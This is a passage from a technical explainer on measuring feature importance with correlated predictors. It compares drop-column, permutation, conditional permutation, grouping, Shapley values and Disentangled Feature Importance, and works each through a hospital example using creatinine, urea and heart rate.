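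In the breast cancer data, the dependence was 0.995 for mean radius, 0.994 for mean perimeter and 0.984 for mean area, as expected, since the radius of a roughly round nucleus largely determines its perimeter and area. Even the least predictable feature, the standard error of symmetry, had a dependence of 0.434. In the linear formula, a dependence of 0.995 multiplies the squared coefficient by 0.005, so the same feature would score 200 times as high if it were independent of the others.

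Parr and colleagues then removed nine features that the others could predict, including mean perimeter and mean area. This had little effect on accuracy, which confirmed that those features were redundant.

This check can find overlap that doesn't show up in a table of pairwise correlations. Doctors calculate the anion gap by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium. If those three were independent and equally variable, the gap's absolute correlation with each would be only 0.58, which might not look alarming. But any one of the four can be calculated exactly from the other three, so all four have a dependence of 1, and dropping any one of them would not make the best predictor less accurate.

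The dependence should be read together with the drop-column score:

- **Low score, low dependence.** The feature probably tells us little about the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if a feature is fully independent of the others and adds nothing once they are known, it doesn't predict the outcome by itself either.
- **Low score, high dependence.** The feature may be useless, or it may be an excellent predictor that has a substitute. The score cannot distinguish these cases.
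- **High score, high dependence.** The small part that the other features cannot reproduce is useful, as in the example of the difference between urea and creatinine.

When a feature's dependence is high, a low score is therefore weak evidence that the feature is unrelated to the outcome. High dependence alone is not a reason to delete the feature, though. Low dependence is not evidence of importance either, since a column of random numbers has a dependence of about zero.

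### What zero and non-zero scores imply

Ewald and colleagues prove that a non-zero score implies that the feature and the outcome are dependent given all the other features, provided that the full and reduced models both make the best possible predictions and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. In a hospital, a non-zero score would then mean that the outcome still varies with the feature among patients who match on every other feature.

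The reverse, that a zero score implies no such dependence, holds in general only for cross-entropy. Squared error misses features that affect only the spread of the outcome, as in the earlier blood pressure example. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) state in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that, under squared error, the population score is zero if and only if the best prediction is the same with and without the feature. For yes-or-no outcomes such as death, a zero score under squared error also implies no such dependence, because the average outcome is the risk of death, which fully describes how likely each outcome is.

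The assumption that both models are the best possible matters more in practice. Raskutti and colleagues give an example with a feature spread evenly between −1 and 1, its square as a second feature, and an outcome equal to that square. The square can be calculated from the first feature, so the best possible predictor would lose nothing without it. But a linear model cannot square a number, so without the second feature it can only predict the average, and its error rises from 0 to 0.089. As with Mentch and Zhou's noise columns, the positive score comes from how the learner works, not from new information.

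One column can also make another redundant without being redundant itself. Suppose one column records each patient's temperature as degrees above or below normal, and a second contains the square of that number. A flexible learner can calculate the square from the first column, so the second scores zero. But the square is the same for a fever and an equally low temperature, so the first column scores above zero if the direction matters. Du and colleagues use this structure to show that if only the size of the deviation matters, both columns score zero, because the learner can get the size from either one.

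Estimating the scores adds further error. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) found that, in simulations with correlated features, the estimated drop-column scores of irrelevant features did not reach zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman, by contrast, simulated an outcome that depended on 21 equally correlated features and estimated the importance of one of them with standard random forests. Because they divided the score by the leftover variance, the correct answer was the same at every correlation. The forests' estimate was too low and fell further as the correlation rose, which they attribute to overfitting. A random forest can therefore make a correlated feature look even less important than the linear formula predicts.

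A trained model can also use a feature that scores zero. If a model averages two identical columns, changing the value in either column changes its prediction, even though deleting one and retraining wouldn't hurt performance.

A feature that scores zero can still affect the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues prove this with a cause that works entirely through another variable in the table. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. If the table includes each patient's blood pressure after treatment, the drug column adds nothing to the prediction and scores zero, even though taking patients off the drug would cause strokes.

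### Is a low score for a redundant feature a mistake?

Verdinelli and Wasserman called the effect of correlation on the score "correlation bias" in *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) and renamed it "correlation distortion" in their 2023 paper. A reader might take a score near zero to mean that the outcome doesn't depend on the feature, even though its coefficient may be large.

The same paper also contains the main defense of the score. An analyst can drop a feature that is perfectly correlated with another without losing accuracy, so a score of zero is correct. "Distortion" is a better word for the problem than "bias", which usually means that an estimate misses its target. Here the target is close to zero, and the problem arises when someone reads the score as the answer to a different question.

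Bladen and colleagues distinguish "model necessity", which drop-column importance measures, from "predictive sensitivity", an existing model's reliance on a feature. They do not argue that either is better. Du and colleagues similarly consider it appropriate to treat shared information as redundant when choosing which features to collect or keep. But they argue that the same scores can mislead when used to explain which measurements carry the predictive signal, because they give little or no credit to a signal that appears in several columns.

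In the kidney example, a hospital that wants to save money by ordering only one of the two blood tests can rely on the score of 0.0475, because dropping either test would reduce R-squared only from 0.555 to 0.531. But a clinician who uses the same ranking to decide whether kidney function or heart rate matters more for these patients would get the wrong answer, since the kidney markers together account for 0.95 units of the outcome's variance and heart rate for 0.16.

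## Dropping a column compared with shuffling it

The two kidney markers, creatinine and urea nitrogen, rank last when an analyst drops columns but first when the analyst shuffles them. Permutation importance shuffles a column without retraining the model, so urea nitrogen's coefficient can't adjust to make up for the lost creatinine information.

Shuffling creatinine also breaks its correlation of 0.9 with urea. If both tests follow bell curves, their standardized values differ by more than 2 in about 1 patient in 130,000 before shuffling and about 1 in 6 after. The held-out table then contains many patients with very high creatinine and normal urea. The model has to extrapolate, which means predicting for patients of a kind almost absent from its training data. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, give the example of a model that uses both sex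 and pregnancy status. Shuffling the pregnancy column records men as pregnant as often as women.

### The score for a linear model

Hooker and colleagues prove that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected permutation importance depends only on the feature's coefficient β and its variance. Averaged over the cases, it is:

permutation importance of *j* = 2 × β² × variance of *j*

When shuffling gives one patient another's value, the prediction changes by β times the difference between the two values. The squared difference between two randomly chosen patients' values is, on average, twice the variance, so the average squared change in the prediction is 2β² times the variance. The other features do not appear in this formula, so correlation with them has no effect on the score.

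In the example, shuffling gives creatinine and urea a score of 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 each and heart rate a score of 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. The drop-column scores were 0.0475 for each kidney marker and 0.16 for heart rate, so shuffling reverses the ranking.

Heart rate scores twice as high when it is shuffled as when it is dropped, even though it is independent of the other two features. A model retrained without heart rate in effect uses the average heart rate for everyone. After shuffling, the original model predicts from wrong heart rates, which adds twice as much error.

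Both rankings are correct. The full model multiplies creatinine by 0.5 and heart rate by 0.4, so wrong creatinine values increase its error more. If a software fault attached creatinine results to the wrong patients, the model's mean squared error would rise by 0.5, compared with 0.32 for the same fault in heart rates. But if the hospital retrained the model without one of these measurements, leaving out heart rate would reduce accuracy more. Clinicians can use the first ranking to see which readings the current model depends on, and the second to see which readings the hospital could do without.

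### Why flexible models exaggerate the score

The linear model uses the same weighted sum for an impossible patient as for any other, and in this example that sum is also the true relationship. Random forests and neural networks don't use a single weighted sum, so their predictions outside the training data may not follow the true relationship.

Hooker and colleagues simulated 2,000 cases with ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, feature 6 had 0, and features 7 to 10 had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network, computed permutation importance for each, and averaged the rankings over 50 repetitions.

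When the features were independent, all three models ranked them in the order of their coefficients. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the linear model still did, but the forest and the neural network ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3, 4 and 5, which had the same coefficient, and often above feature 9, which had a larger one. In a second experiment, the team varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. Larger samples removed the error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

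A simpler simulation shows where the error comes from. The outcome was feature 1 plus noise, and feature 2 was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with feature 1. The forests, each trained on 200 cases, predicted well where both features were high or both were low. The two corners where one feature is high and the other is low had no cases, so a tree can only reuse the average outcome of a group of cases from the edge of the data. Some trees used cases with both features high, and others used cases with both low. Shuffling feature 2 moves many cases into these corners, so the predictions change and the irrelevant feature appears important. In a hospital, some trees would give a patient with high creatinine and normal urea the average outcome of patients with kidney failure, and others would give the average outcome of healthy patients.

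Hooker and colleagues also point out that analysts who repeatedly delete the lowest-ranked feature may keep two correlated features that add little to each other and discard a third that predicts more. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature appeared important when the team only shuffled its column, but it ranked low when they retrained the forest after shuffling. An analyst using the first ranking might have kept temperature and discarded the year.

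The size of the error depends on the type of model. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) trained several models to predict house prices in Boston. One, a linear regression that included products of pairs of features, had an R-squared of about 0.92 on test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised its mean squared error by about 220. Prices in the data set have a variance of about 84, so the shuffled model was far worse than guessing the average price for every house. When they allowed only realistic values, the increase in error fell to about 0.72.

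The random forest's scores changed much less, probably because a forest averages prices from its training data and so cannot predict a price outside their range, a limit that a product of two features doesn't have. Forests can still get the ranking wrong, as the simulations show, but they are less likely to produce absurd numbers.

The first version of Hooker and Mentch's *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (2019) called these methods flawed. The final version separates two effects. First, shuffling ignores correlation even when the analyst knows the true function, and whether that matters depends on the application. Second, shuffling the inputs to a trained model adds extrapolation errors, which make the score a poor estimate of the true function's score. The reversed order in the kidney example comes entirely from the first effect.

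### At least one more model

Hooker and colleagues argue that when features are correlated, an analyst cannot get a trustworthy score from the trained model alone. Avoiding extrapolation takes at least one more model. The analyst can either retrain the outcome model after dropping or shuffling the column, or train a model that predicts realistic values of the feature from the other features. In their simulations, all of these approaches ranked the features in the same order and gave correlated features lower scores than shuffling without retraining did.

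Hooker and colleagues would ideally replace the feature with realistic values and then retrain the model, because Mentch and Zhou found that noise columns can improve a forest's predictions. They added noise columns that were correlated with real features and tested whether the columns were important. Retraining on shuffled copies often produced far more false alarms than the expected 5%, because shuffling also destroyed the columns' correlation with the real features. Using copies that preserved this correlation brought the rate back to about 5%.

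Using a model of the feature without retraining the outcome model is called conditional permutation. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, study a version that works as follows for creatinine:

1. Train a simple model to predict creatinine from the other features.
2. Subtract each patient's predicted creatinine from the actual value. The remainder is the part that the other features cannot predict.
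3. Shuffle the remainders among the patients.
4. Add each patient's new remainder to their own predicted creatinine, and measure the original model's error on these values.

Suppose a patient's standardized urea is 2, so their predicted creatinine is 1.8. If their actual creatinine is 2.1, the remainder is 0.3. Replacing it with another patient's remainder of −0.4 gives a new creatinine of 1.4, which is still high and plausible for their urea.

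The linear formula still applies, but it uses the variance of the remainder instead of the variance of the whole feature. Urea leaves 0.19 of creatinine's variance unexplained, so creatinine's score is 2 × 0.5² × 0.19 = 0.095.

| Feature | Coefficient | Drop-column importance | Permutation importance | Conditional permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 0.5 | 0.0475 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| Urea nitrogen | 0.5 | 0.0475 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
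| Heart rate | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that a feature's conditional shuffling score is twice its drop-column score for squared error and the best possible models, whether or not those models are linear. The two methods then rank features identically. This corrects Hooker and colleagues, who had claimed that the scores were equal, although their own formula for linear models included the factor of two.

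The factor disappears if the analyst draws many realistic creatinine values for each patient and averages the model's predictions before measuring the error. With *n* draws, the score is 1 + 1/*n* times the drop-column score, so with 100 draws it is 1% higher. In the example, averaging the full model over realistic creatinine values gives 0.95 × urea + 0.4 × heart rate, the same model that retraining without creatinine produces.

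With limited data, drop-column importance and conditional permutation can give different estimates. Drop-column importance subtracts the errors of two separately trained models, whose flaws do not cancel out, while conditional permutation scores the same model twice. For an irrelevant feature in a linear model with normally distributed features, Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that ten times as much training data reduces the bias of drop-column importance about tenfold and the bias of conditional permutation about a hundredfold. This advantage depends on the features being easy to predict from one another, which may not be true of hospital data with skewed results and many missing values.

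### Keeping the shuffled values realistic

Conditional permutation can also produce impossible values. Hooker and colleagues trace the idea to a 2008 proposal by Carolin Strobl and colleagues, which shuffles a feature only among cases that are similar on the other features. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that with many features, these groups must be wide to contain enough cases, so the model has to extrapolate again. Shuffling remainders has a different weakness, because a patient with low predicted creatinine could get a large negative remainder and end up with a value below zero.

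Borgonovo and colleagues propose a fix for this. They replace each value with its position on a bell curve according to its rank, shuffle the remainders on that scale, and convert the results back, which keeps the new values within the observed range. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted features jointly follow a normal distribution. Their second method uses the same conversion to make "knockoffs", artificial copies that keep the correlations among features but contain no extra information about the outcome.

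They tested both methods on the ten-feature simulation from Hooker and colleagues. As the correlation between features 1 and 2 rose from 0 to 0.9, the correct conditional score for each of the two fell from 0.1667 to 0.0332. Both methods came close to the correct scores with the linear model and the neural network, and were less consistent with the random forest. But on the Boston data, the knockoff method gave the zoning feature a score of 54, compared with 0.72 for the shuffled remainders, so the choice of method can greatly change the score.

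Their third approach moves each case's value only to the ends of a small interval around it and records how steeply the prediction changes. One score based on these changes gave features 1 and 2 the same importance as features 3, 4 and 5, as if all were independent. This score could therefore show an analyst how strongly a model responds to a feature, regardless of correlation, without creating impossible cases. However, it depends on the interval width, and a second score from the same intervals ranked the features incorrectly.

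An analyst can also check whether plain shuffling is safe before turning to these methods. In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) designed such a test for random forests. They add a column of random numbers to the table before training. After shuffling a feature, they measure the average distance from each case to the training cases that the forest uses to predict it. They then do the same after shuffling the random column, which is independent of the other columns. If the distances are clearly larger for the real feature, shuffling it has forced the forest to extrapolate.

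In a simulation with eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, the test gave the correlated pair p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002. The independent features typically had p-values above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are uncorrelated. In another simulation, most features were in correlated groups of three. Permutation importance ranked the two independent features last among the real ones, while conditional permutation ranked them first.

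Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional scores as the true importance, so they count the whole gap between the two scores as inflation. But in the kidney example, the scores are 0.5 and 0.095 without extrapolation error. A low p-value is therefore a good reason to distrust a permutation score, but a high p-value does not mean the score measures what the feature adds to the others. The test also loses power as the number of features grows, because distances between cases become more alike. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining the features into a few groups, which is less helpful to someone who wants a score for one blood test.

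### Explaining a model or explaining a learner

Shuffling a column tests one trained model, while dropping it and retraining gives information about the learning algorithm and the data. In *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, Molnar concludes that dropping is unsuitable for auditing a particular model but useful for choosing features or studying the phenomenon behind the data.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, accept that retraining changes what an analyst measures in practice, but argue that the methods can still be compared. In their view, a model stands in for the unknown process that generated the data, and analysts should first ask which property of that process a score estimates. They also dispute the common belief that permutation importance reflects how well a feature predicts alone.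 They prove under standard assumptions that, if the model is the best possible and no feature can be calculated exactly from the others, shuffling a feature gives a score of zero exactly when that feature adds nothing to the rest. Under these conditions, dropping, shuffling and conditional permutation agree on which features are useless and differ only in how they score the others.

Blesch, Watson and Wright (2022), in *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data*, simulated 200 cases in which one feature influenced both the outcome and a second feature. The second feature added nothing once the first was known, but a random forest still gave it a positive permutation score, probably because the forest had used it as a partial substitute for the first. A conditional score was about zero. The positive score is misleading for someone studying the outcome but useful for someone auditing the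 forest, because the forest's predictions do change with the second feature.

An audit of a deployed model should therefore keep the model fixed. Suppose a hospital wants to check whether its mortality model relies on patients' insurance type, which can largely be predicted from other columns. Dropping the insurance column and retraining might change almost nothing, even if the deployed model gives that column a large weight. Shuffling the column would expose this. Blesch and colleagues also recommend scores of this kind for checking fairness. The auditor should also run conditional permutation, which needs an extra model of the insurance column but leaves the deployed model unchanged. If the shuffling score is high and the conditional score is low, the model either relies on information that other columns share or extrapolates badly, and a test such as TRIP can help tell which.

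When the hospital is deciding whether to keep ordering a test, conditional permutation can serve as a first screen, because it estimates the same quantity as dropping the column and retraining, apart from the factor of two. But before the hospital stops ordering the test, it should train the reduced model and check its predictions, because that is the model it would then use for its patients.

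## Remedies for correlated features

Statisticians have proposed several ways to score features that share information. Most of them change the question that the score answers, so they can give very different numbers for the same data. In the kidney example, dropping one column at a time ranks heart rate above creatinine and urea nitrogen, which have a correlation of 0.9. All the remedies reverse that order:

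| Method | Creatinine | Urea nitrogen | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one column at a time | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.16 |
| Drop the kidney markers as a group | 0.95 for the pair | 0.95 for the pair | 0.16 |
| Set aside overlapping features first | 0.9025 | 0.9025 | 0.16 |
| Shapley value | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.16 |
| Normalized score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Decorrelated score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
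| Disentangled Feature Importance | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.16 |

Heart rate always scores 0.16 because it shares no information with the other features.

### Dropping correlated features as a group

The simplest remedy is to delete all the overlapping columns at once and retrain. Without creatinine and urea, the best model is 0.4 × heart rate, with an error of 1.84 compared with 0.89 for the full model. The pair therefore scores 0.95, almost six times heart rate's score. This score is still easy to interpret as the accuracy the hospital would lose if it had neither test. Grouping also takes less computation, because the analyst trains one reduced model per group instead of one per feature.

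Dropping correlated features as a group tells the analyst nothing about the individual members. *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (2025) notes that grouping makes it easier to detect a real effect, but that control over false alarms then applies only to whole groups. If a group of kidney measurements passes a significance test, the analyst cannot conclude that creatinine in particular matters.

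Someone also has to choose the groups, either by following clinical practice or by using a clustering algorithm. Laboratories usually report creatinine and urea together in a basic metabolic panel, along with sodium, potassium and glucose, so a hospital deciding whether to order the panel should drop all five columns together. A clustering algorithm instead groups columns with similar patterns of values. According to the same paper, the choice of algorithm and settings critically affects the results, and there is no obvious way to choose them.

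The ranking can change with how the features are grouped. APACHE II, an older severity score, uses creatinine and heart rate but not urea. An analyst who grouped features by whether they appear in APACHE II would put creatinine with heart rate and leave urea by itself. Creatinine and heart rate would together score 0.2075 and urea 0.0475, so kidney function would again look unimportant. With the best possible models, adding a feature to a group can never lower the group's score, so a panel of ten tests also has an advantage over a panel of two.

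*LUCID* (2026) proposes two checks on a group of features. The first measures how well features outside the group predict its members, and the second measures how much the members improve the prediction of one another beyond that. For creatinine and urea, the first check gives 0 and the second gives 0.81, so they belong in the same group. For creatinine and heart rate, the first gives about 0.4, because urea predicts creatinine, and the second gives 0. In one of the paper's examples, humidity and season scored 0.298 on the first check and 0.054 on the second, so each added little to the prediction of the other once the other features were known.

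A group's score still depends on which columns remain in the table. *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS--WISE photometric classification* (2026) shows this with a model that classifies objects in sky surveys, though the study shuffled columns instead of dropping them. Shuffling three measures of an object's shape separately gave importances that summed to 0.0007, and shuffling them together gave 0.0021. In a model trained without redshift, a measure of how much an object's light has stretched, the same group scored 0.1422. Likewise, if the hospital's table contained a third kidney marker, such as cystatin C, dropping only creatinine and urea could reduce the model's performance very little.

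Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest a way to explore groups of features without choosing one in advance. The analyst scores a single feature, adds the feature most correlated with it, scores the pair, and continues until the group contains every feature. In the example, creatinine alone scores 0.0475, creatinine and urea together score 0.95, and adding heart rate raises the score to 1.11. The large jump at the second step shows that creatinine scored low alone because the model could use urea in its place.

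### Setting aside the overlapping features first

An analyst can score each correlated feature separately by first removing its substitutes. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) divides the features into groups that are at most weakly correlated with one another. To score a feature, it removes the whole group, adds that feature back, and records the gain in accuracy. In the kidney example, the error without either marker is 1.84. Adding creatinine back reduces the error to 0.9375, so creatinine scores 0.9025. Urea gets the same score.

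These scores cannot be added together, because the information that the kidney markers share would count twice. The three scores would sum to 1.965, although the features together explain only 1.11 of the outcome's variance. A feature can also score above zero only because it is correlated with another feature. If the outcome depended on urea with a coefficient of 1 and not on creatinine, creatinine would still score 0.81.

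Verdinelli and Wasserman considered a similar method in 2021, which they called simple but "somewhat ad-hoc". It deletes every feature whose correlation with the one being scored exceeds a cutoff, 0.5 in their examples. The score can depend heavily on the cutoff. If the correlation between creatinine and urea were 0.49, urea would stay in the model and creatinine would score 0.19. At 0.51, urea would be deleted and creatinine would score 0.57.

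### Averaging over subsets with Shapley values

The two scores for creatinine above, 0.0475 and 0.9025, differ only because one model already has urea. The Shapley value averages a feature's score over every combination of other features the model might already have. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the reduction in error.

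To find creatinine's value, the analyst trains a model with and without creatinine for every subset of the other features, then takes a weighted average of the differences. Each subset's weight is the share of all possible orders of adding the features in which exactly that subset comes before creatinine.

| Features already in the model | Error without creatinine | Error with creatinine | Gain | Weight |
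|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.0975 | 0.9025 | 1/3 |
| Urea | 1.0975 | 1.05 | 0.0475 | 1/6 |
| Heart rate | 1.84 | 0.9375 | 0.9025 | 1/6 |
| Urea and heart rate | 0.9375 | 0.89 | 0.0475 | 1/3 |

The gain is 0.9025 in half of the orders and 0.0475 in the other half, so creatinine's Shapley value is (0.9025 + 0.0475) / 2 = 0.475. Urea has the same value by symmetry. With heart rate's 0.16, the three values sum to 1.11, the variance the features explain together. Neither of the previous methods has this property.

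Each gain in the table is a drop-column score for a smaller model, so Verdinelli and Wasserman describe the Shapley value as a weighted average of drop-column scores. They dispute that averaging solves the problem of correlation. In the kidney example, the Shapley value rises with correlation, while the drop-column score falls. When the two markers are independent, each has a score of 0.25 by either method. With the same coefficients, the Shapley value is 0.475 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.5 at a correlation of 1, where the drop-column score is 0.

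Their main objection is that a feature with no role of its own can receive a large share. They consider an outcome that depends on features 2 to *d*, each with a coefficient of γ, while feature 1 has a coefficient of zero. All *d* features are identical and have a variance of 1. The outcome is then (*d* − 1) × γ times the common feature, plus noise, so the features together explain γ²(*d* − 1)² of its variance. The Shapley values have to sum to that total, and identical features must have equal values. Feature 1's share is therefore:

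Shapley value of feature 1 = γ²(*d* − 1)² / *d*

With five features and γ = 1, the total is 16 and feature 1's share is 3.2. Verdinelli and Wasserman print this share as γ²*d*², which cannot be right because it exceeds the total. The mistake does not affect their argument, since the correct share also grows with *d*.

An equal split is reasonable when the columns are identical, though, because no amount of data can show which of them has the zero coefficient. The objection is stronger for features that are merely similar. Suppose again that the outcome depends on urea with a coefficient of 1 and not on creatinine, and that the two have a correlation of 0.9. Creatinine reduces the error by 0.81 if it is added before urea and by nothing if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 0.405. That is more than twice heart rate's 0.16, even though enough data would show that the model doesn't need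 creatinine.

*MinShap* (2026) gives another example, a chain in which feature 1 influences feature 2, which influences feature 3, and only feature 3 directly influences the outcome. Each step adds independent noise with a variance of 1. Once feature 3 is known, the first two add nothing, so their drop-column scores are zero. Their Shapley values, which average over the six orders in which the features can be added, are 0.33 and 0.83, compared with 1.83 for feature 3. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that this undermines the use of Shapley values for selecting features.

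Verdinelli and Wasserman also question the axioms from which Shapley derived the formula. The axioms make sense for dividing winnings, but it is unclear why a feature's importance should depend on how it performs in many poor models that nobody would use, or why importances should add up when features interact. A Shapley value of 7.2 also has no direct meaning, unlike a drop-column score of 7.2.

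Shapley values also take much more computation. With 41 features, there are about a trillion (2⁴⁰) subsets to consider for each feature. Analysts sample subsets instead, but accurate estimates require a number of samples proportional to the number of cases, which can mean training thousands of models. Treating each group of overlapping features as one feature reduces the number of subsets. In the kidney example, the kidney pair would then have a Shapley value of 0.95, the same as its group-removal score.

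### Correcting the score for correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman's normalized score divides a feature's drop-column score by the part of that feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model, the result is the feature's squared coefficient. This is 0.0475 / 0.19 = 0.25 for both creatinine and urea, and 0.16 / 1 = 0.16 for heart rate. These scores are exactly half the permutation scores of 0.5 and 0.32, so they rank the features in the same order. Unlike shuffling, this method does not create patients with impossible combinations of values.

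The analyst must train another model for each feature to predict it from the others. The result also no longer shows how much accuracy the hospital would lose by dropping the test.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies errors. If the estimated drop in accuracy is wrong by 0.01, the normalized score for creatinine is wrong by about 0.05. At a correlation of 0.99, the other feature leaves only 0.02 of the variance unexplained, and the same error changes the score by 0.5, twice the correct value. Random forests also underestimate the drop when features are correlated. Verdinelli and Wasserman largely corrected this in their linear simulation by fitting a linear regression first and training the forest only on what the regression could not explain. Du and colleagues used ordinary forests in a similar simulation and found that the normalized score of the one important feature still fell when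 its correlation with another feature rose to 0.8.

In models that are not linear, the normalized score still depends on correlation. The decorrelated score is meant to remove that dependence entirely. It is the normalized drop-column score that a feature would have if its values were independent of all the other features, while the relationship between the features and the outcome stayed the same. For creatinine, the analyst would:

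1. Train the full model.
2. Combine each patient's creatinine with every other patient's remaining features, and predict the outcome for each combination.
3. For each set of remaining features, average the predictions over all the creatinine values. This average replaces the reduced model.
4. Average the squared gaps between the predictions from steps 2 and 3, and divide by the variance of creatinine.

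In the example, the gap is 0.5 times the standardized creatinine value, so the score is 0.25. But step 2 ignores the correlation between creatinine and urea, so this score has the same extrapolation problem as shuffling. Verdinelli and Wasserman showed this with an outcome equal to 5 times one feature plus noise, and a second feature that closely followed the square of the first. The decorrelated score was far too low because large areas of the table contained almost no cases.

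The decorrelated score is also harder to estimate without bias. Halving the model's error only halves the bias in this score, whereas it cuts the bias in the drop-column score to about a quarter, because that bias is roughly proportional to the square of the error. A correction exists in theory, but it requires estimating how densely the data cover each region of feature values. That estimate is worst when features are strongly correlated, which is when an analyst would most want to use the score.

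The paper calls correcting for correlation "a Faustian bargain" because removing the effect of correlation from the quantity being estimated makes that quantity harder to estimate. In their 2021 paper, Verdinelli and Wasserman made the estimate easier by assuming a simpler form for the model, such as a fixed coefficient for creatinine plus any function of the other features. The score then depends on that assumption being approximately right.

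They ultimately recommend the normalized drop-column score as the simplest and most reliable choice, and advise against Shapley values for general use. They see one advantage in the decorrelated score. If two columns are identical, the ordinary drop-column score is zero, but any confidence interval for the decorrelated score would be infinitely wide, which correctly shows that the data cannot separate the two columns.

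*Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) tries to remove the correlation during training by weighting cases so that the feature of interest is roughly unrelated to the others in the weighted data. This consistently improved the importance scores in the paper's experiments, and predictions for ordinary test cases stayed about as accurate. With a correlation of 0.9, though, any such method has to rely heavily on the few patients whose creatinine and urea levels don't follow the usual pattern.

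### Detecting overlapping pairs

Before choosing a remedy, an analyst has to know which features overlap. *iLOCO* does this by comparing three drop-column scores:

pair score = score of *j* + score of *k* − score of dropping *j* and *k* together

For creatinine and urea, the pair score is 0.0475 + 0.0475 − 0.95 = −0.855. A strongly negative score means that two features are useful but can replace each other. For creatinine and heart rate, the score is 0.0475 + 0.16 − 0.2075 = 0.

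A positive score is supposed to identify an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. For example, if an outcome occurs exactly when two coin flips differ, dropping either flip raises the squared error from 0 to 0.25, and dropping both also raises it to 0.25. The pair score is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = +0.25.

This interpretation is only safe when the features are independent. In the earlier example, where the outcome is urea minus creatinine, the markers don't interact because each has a fixed coefficient. But each marker has a drop-column importance of 0.19 and the two together have 0.2, so the pair score is +0.18. An interaction and an overlap can also cancel out and leave a score near zero. When features are correlated, a strongly negative score is therefore more informative than a positive one.

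The paper tested the negative scores on simulated data in which two important features had a correlation of 0.3 or 0.9. As the effect of these two features grew, they reliably had the most negative pair score. Ordinary drop-column importance often failed to rank them first and second, especially when the correlation was 0.9.

Dropping features in pairs can miss larger sets of substitutes. If a table has three near-copies of a marker, dropping any two leaves the third, so the score for each of those pairs is close to zero. The paper extends the formula to larger sets, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Even pairs require 820 reduced models for 41 features. The paper's faster version trains thousands of small models on random subsets of rows and columns, then averages the models that include neither feature of a given pair. This version works only if the analyst is willing to use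 such a collection of small models for the predictions as well.

### Disentangled Feature Importance

Du and colleagues approach the problem from the other side. Instead of correcting a score for correlated features, they first convert the features into new ones that are independent. Their method has three steps:

1. Transform the table's features into the same number of independent features. The method uses optimal transport, which looks for the conversion that moves the data as little as possible.
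2. Score each new feature. Because the new features are independent, correlation cannot distort these scores.
3. Return the scores to the original features, according to how strongly each original feature changes when each new feature changes.

If creatinine and urea are normally distributed, the first new feature is mostly creatinine with some urea, and the second is the reverse. Each new feature scores 0.475. About 72% of the first one's score goes back to creatinine and 28% to urea, and the split is reversed for the second, so creatinine and urea also get 0.475 each. In this linear case, the method divides R-squared the same way as one Genizi published in 1993, and the scores sum to the 1.11 that the features explain.

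The result is the same as the Shapley value, and the match does not depend on the equal coefficients. If urea has a coefficient of 1 and creatinine has a coefficient of 0, Disentangled Feature Importance gives creatinine 0.405, which is also its Shapley value. Wasserman co-wrote both the paper on this method and the critique of Shapley values, but the two papers have different aims. Du and colleagues want a feature to score above zero if it carries useful information, even when other features make it redundant. They say that a high score doesn't mean a feature is indispensable, and that the method should not be used to choose a minimal set of features.

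The method's main practical advantage over Shapley values is speed, because it does not require training reduced models. In simulations with 2,000 cases, it gave most of the credit to the feature that determined the outcome and some to a feature correlated with it. The results were less convincing when one feature was approximately the square of another. The outcome depended only on the first, but the second also received credit. Du and colleagues say this case does not fit the method's assumptions.

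They also applied it to 611 samples of HIV, with 832 features in 14 groups, to find what makes the virus resistant to an antibody called VRC01. The highest-scoring groups described the place where the antibody binds and the sugars attached to the virus's surface. An earlier analysis of the same data, using a different measure of importance, also found these features central. The agreement supports the biological finding, but it isn't evidence that the method divided the credit correctly among overlapping groups, since nobody knows the right division.

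The scores also depend on the transformation. In one of the paper's examples, two identical columns have coefficients of 0.5 each, and the transformation produces one new feature equal to the common column and another that is pure noise. Each original column then scores 1, the full variance that the two explain together. The transformation used for the kidney markers would give each column 0.5 as their correlation approached 1. Du and colleagues accept that their method defines a family of scores, and they recommend reporting the settings and checking whether they change the ranking. They also warn that the transformation is hard to estimate when a table has many features and relatively few cases, which is common in hospital data.

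## Telling a real drop from noise

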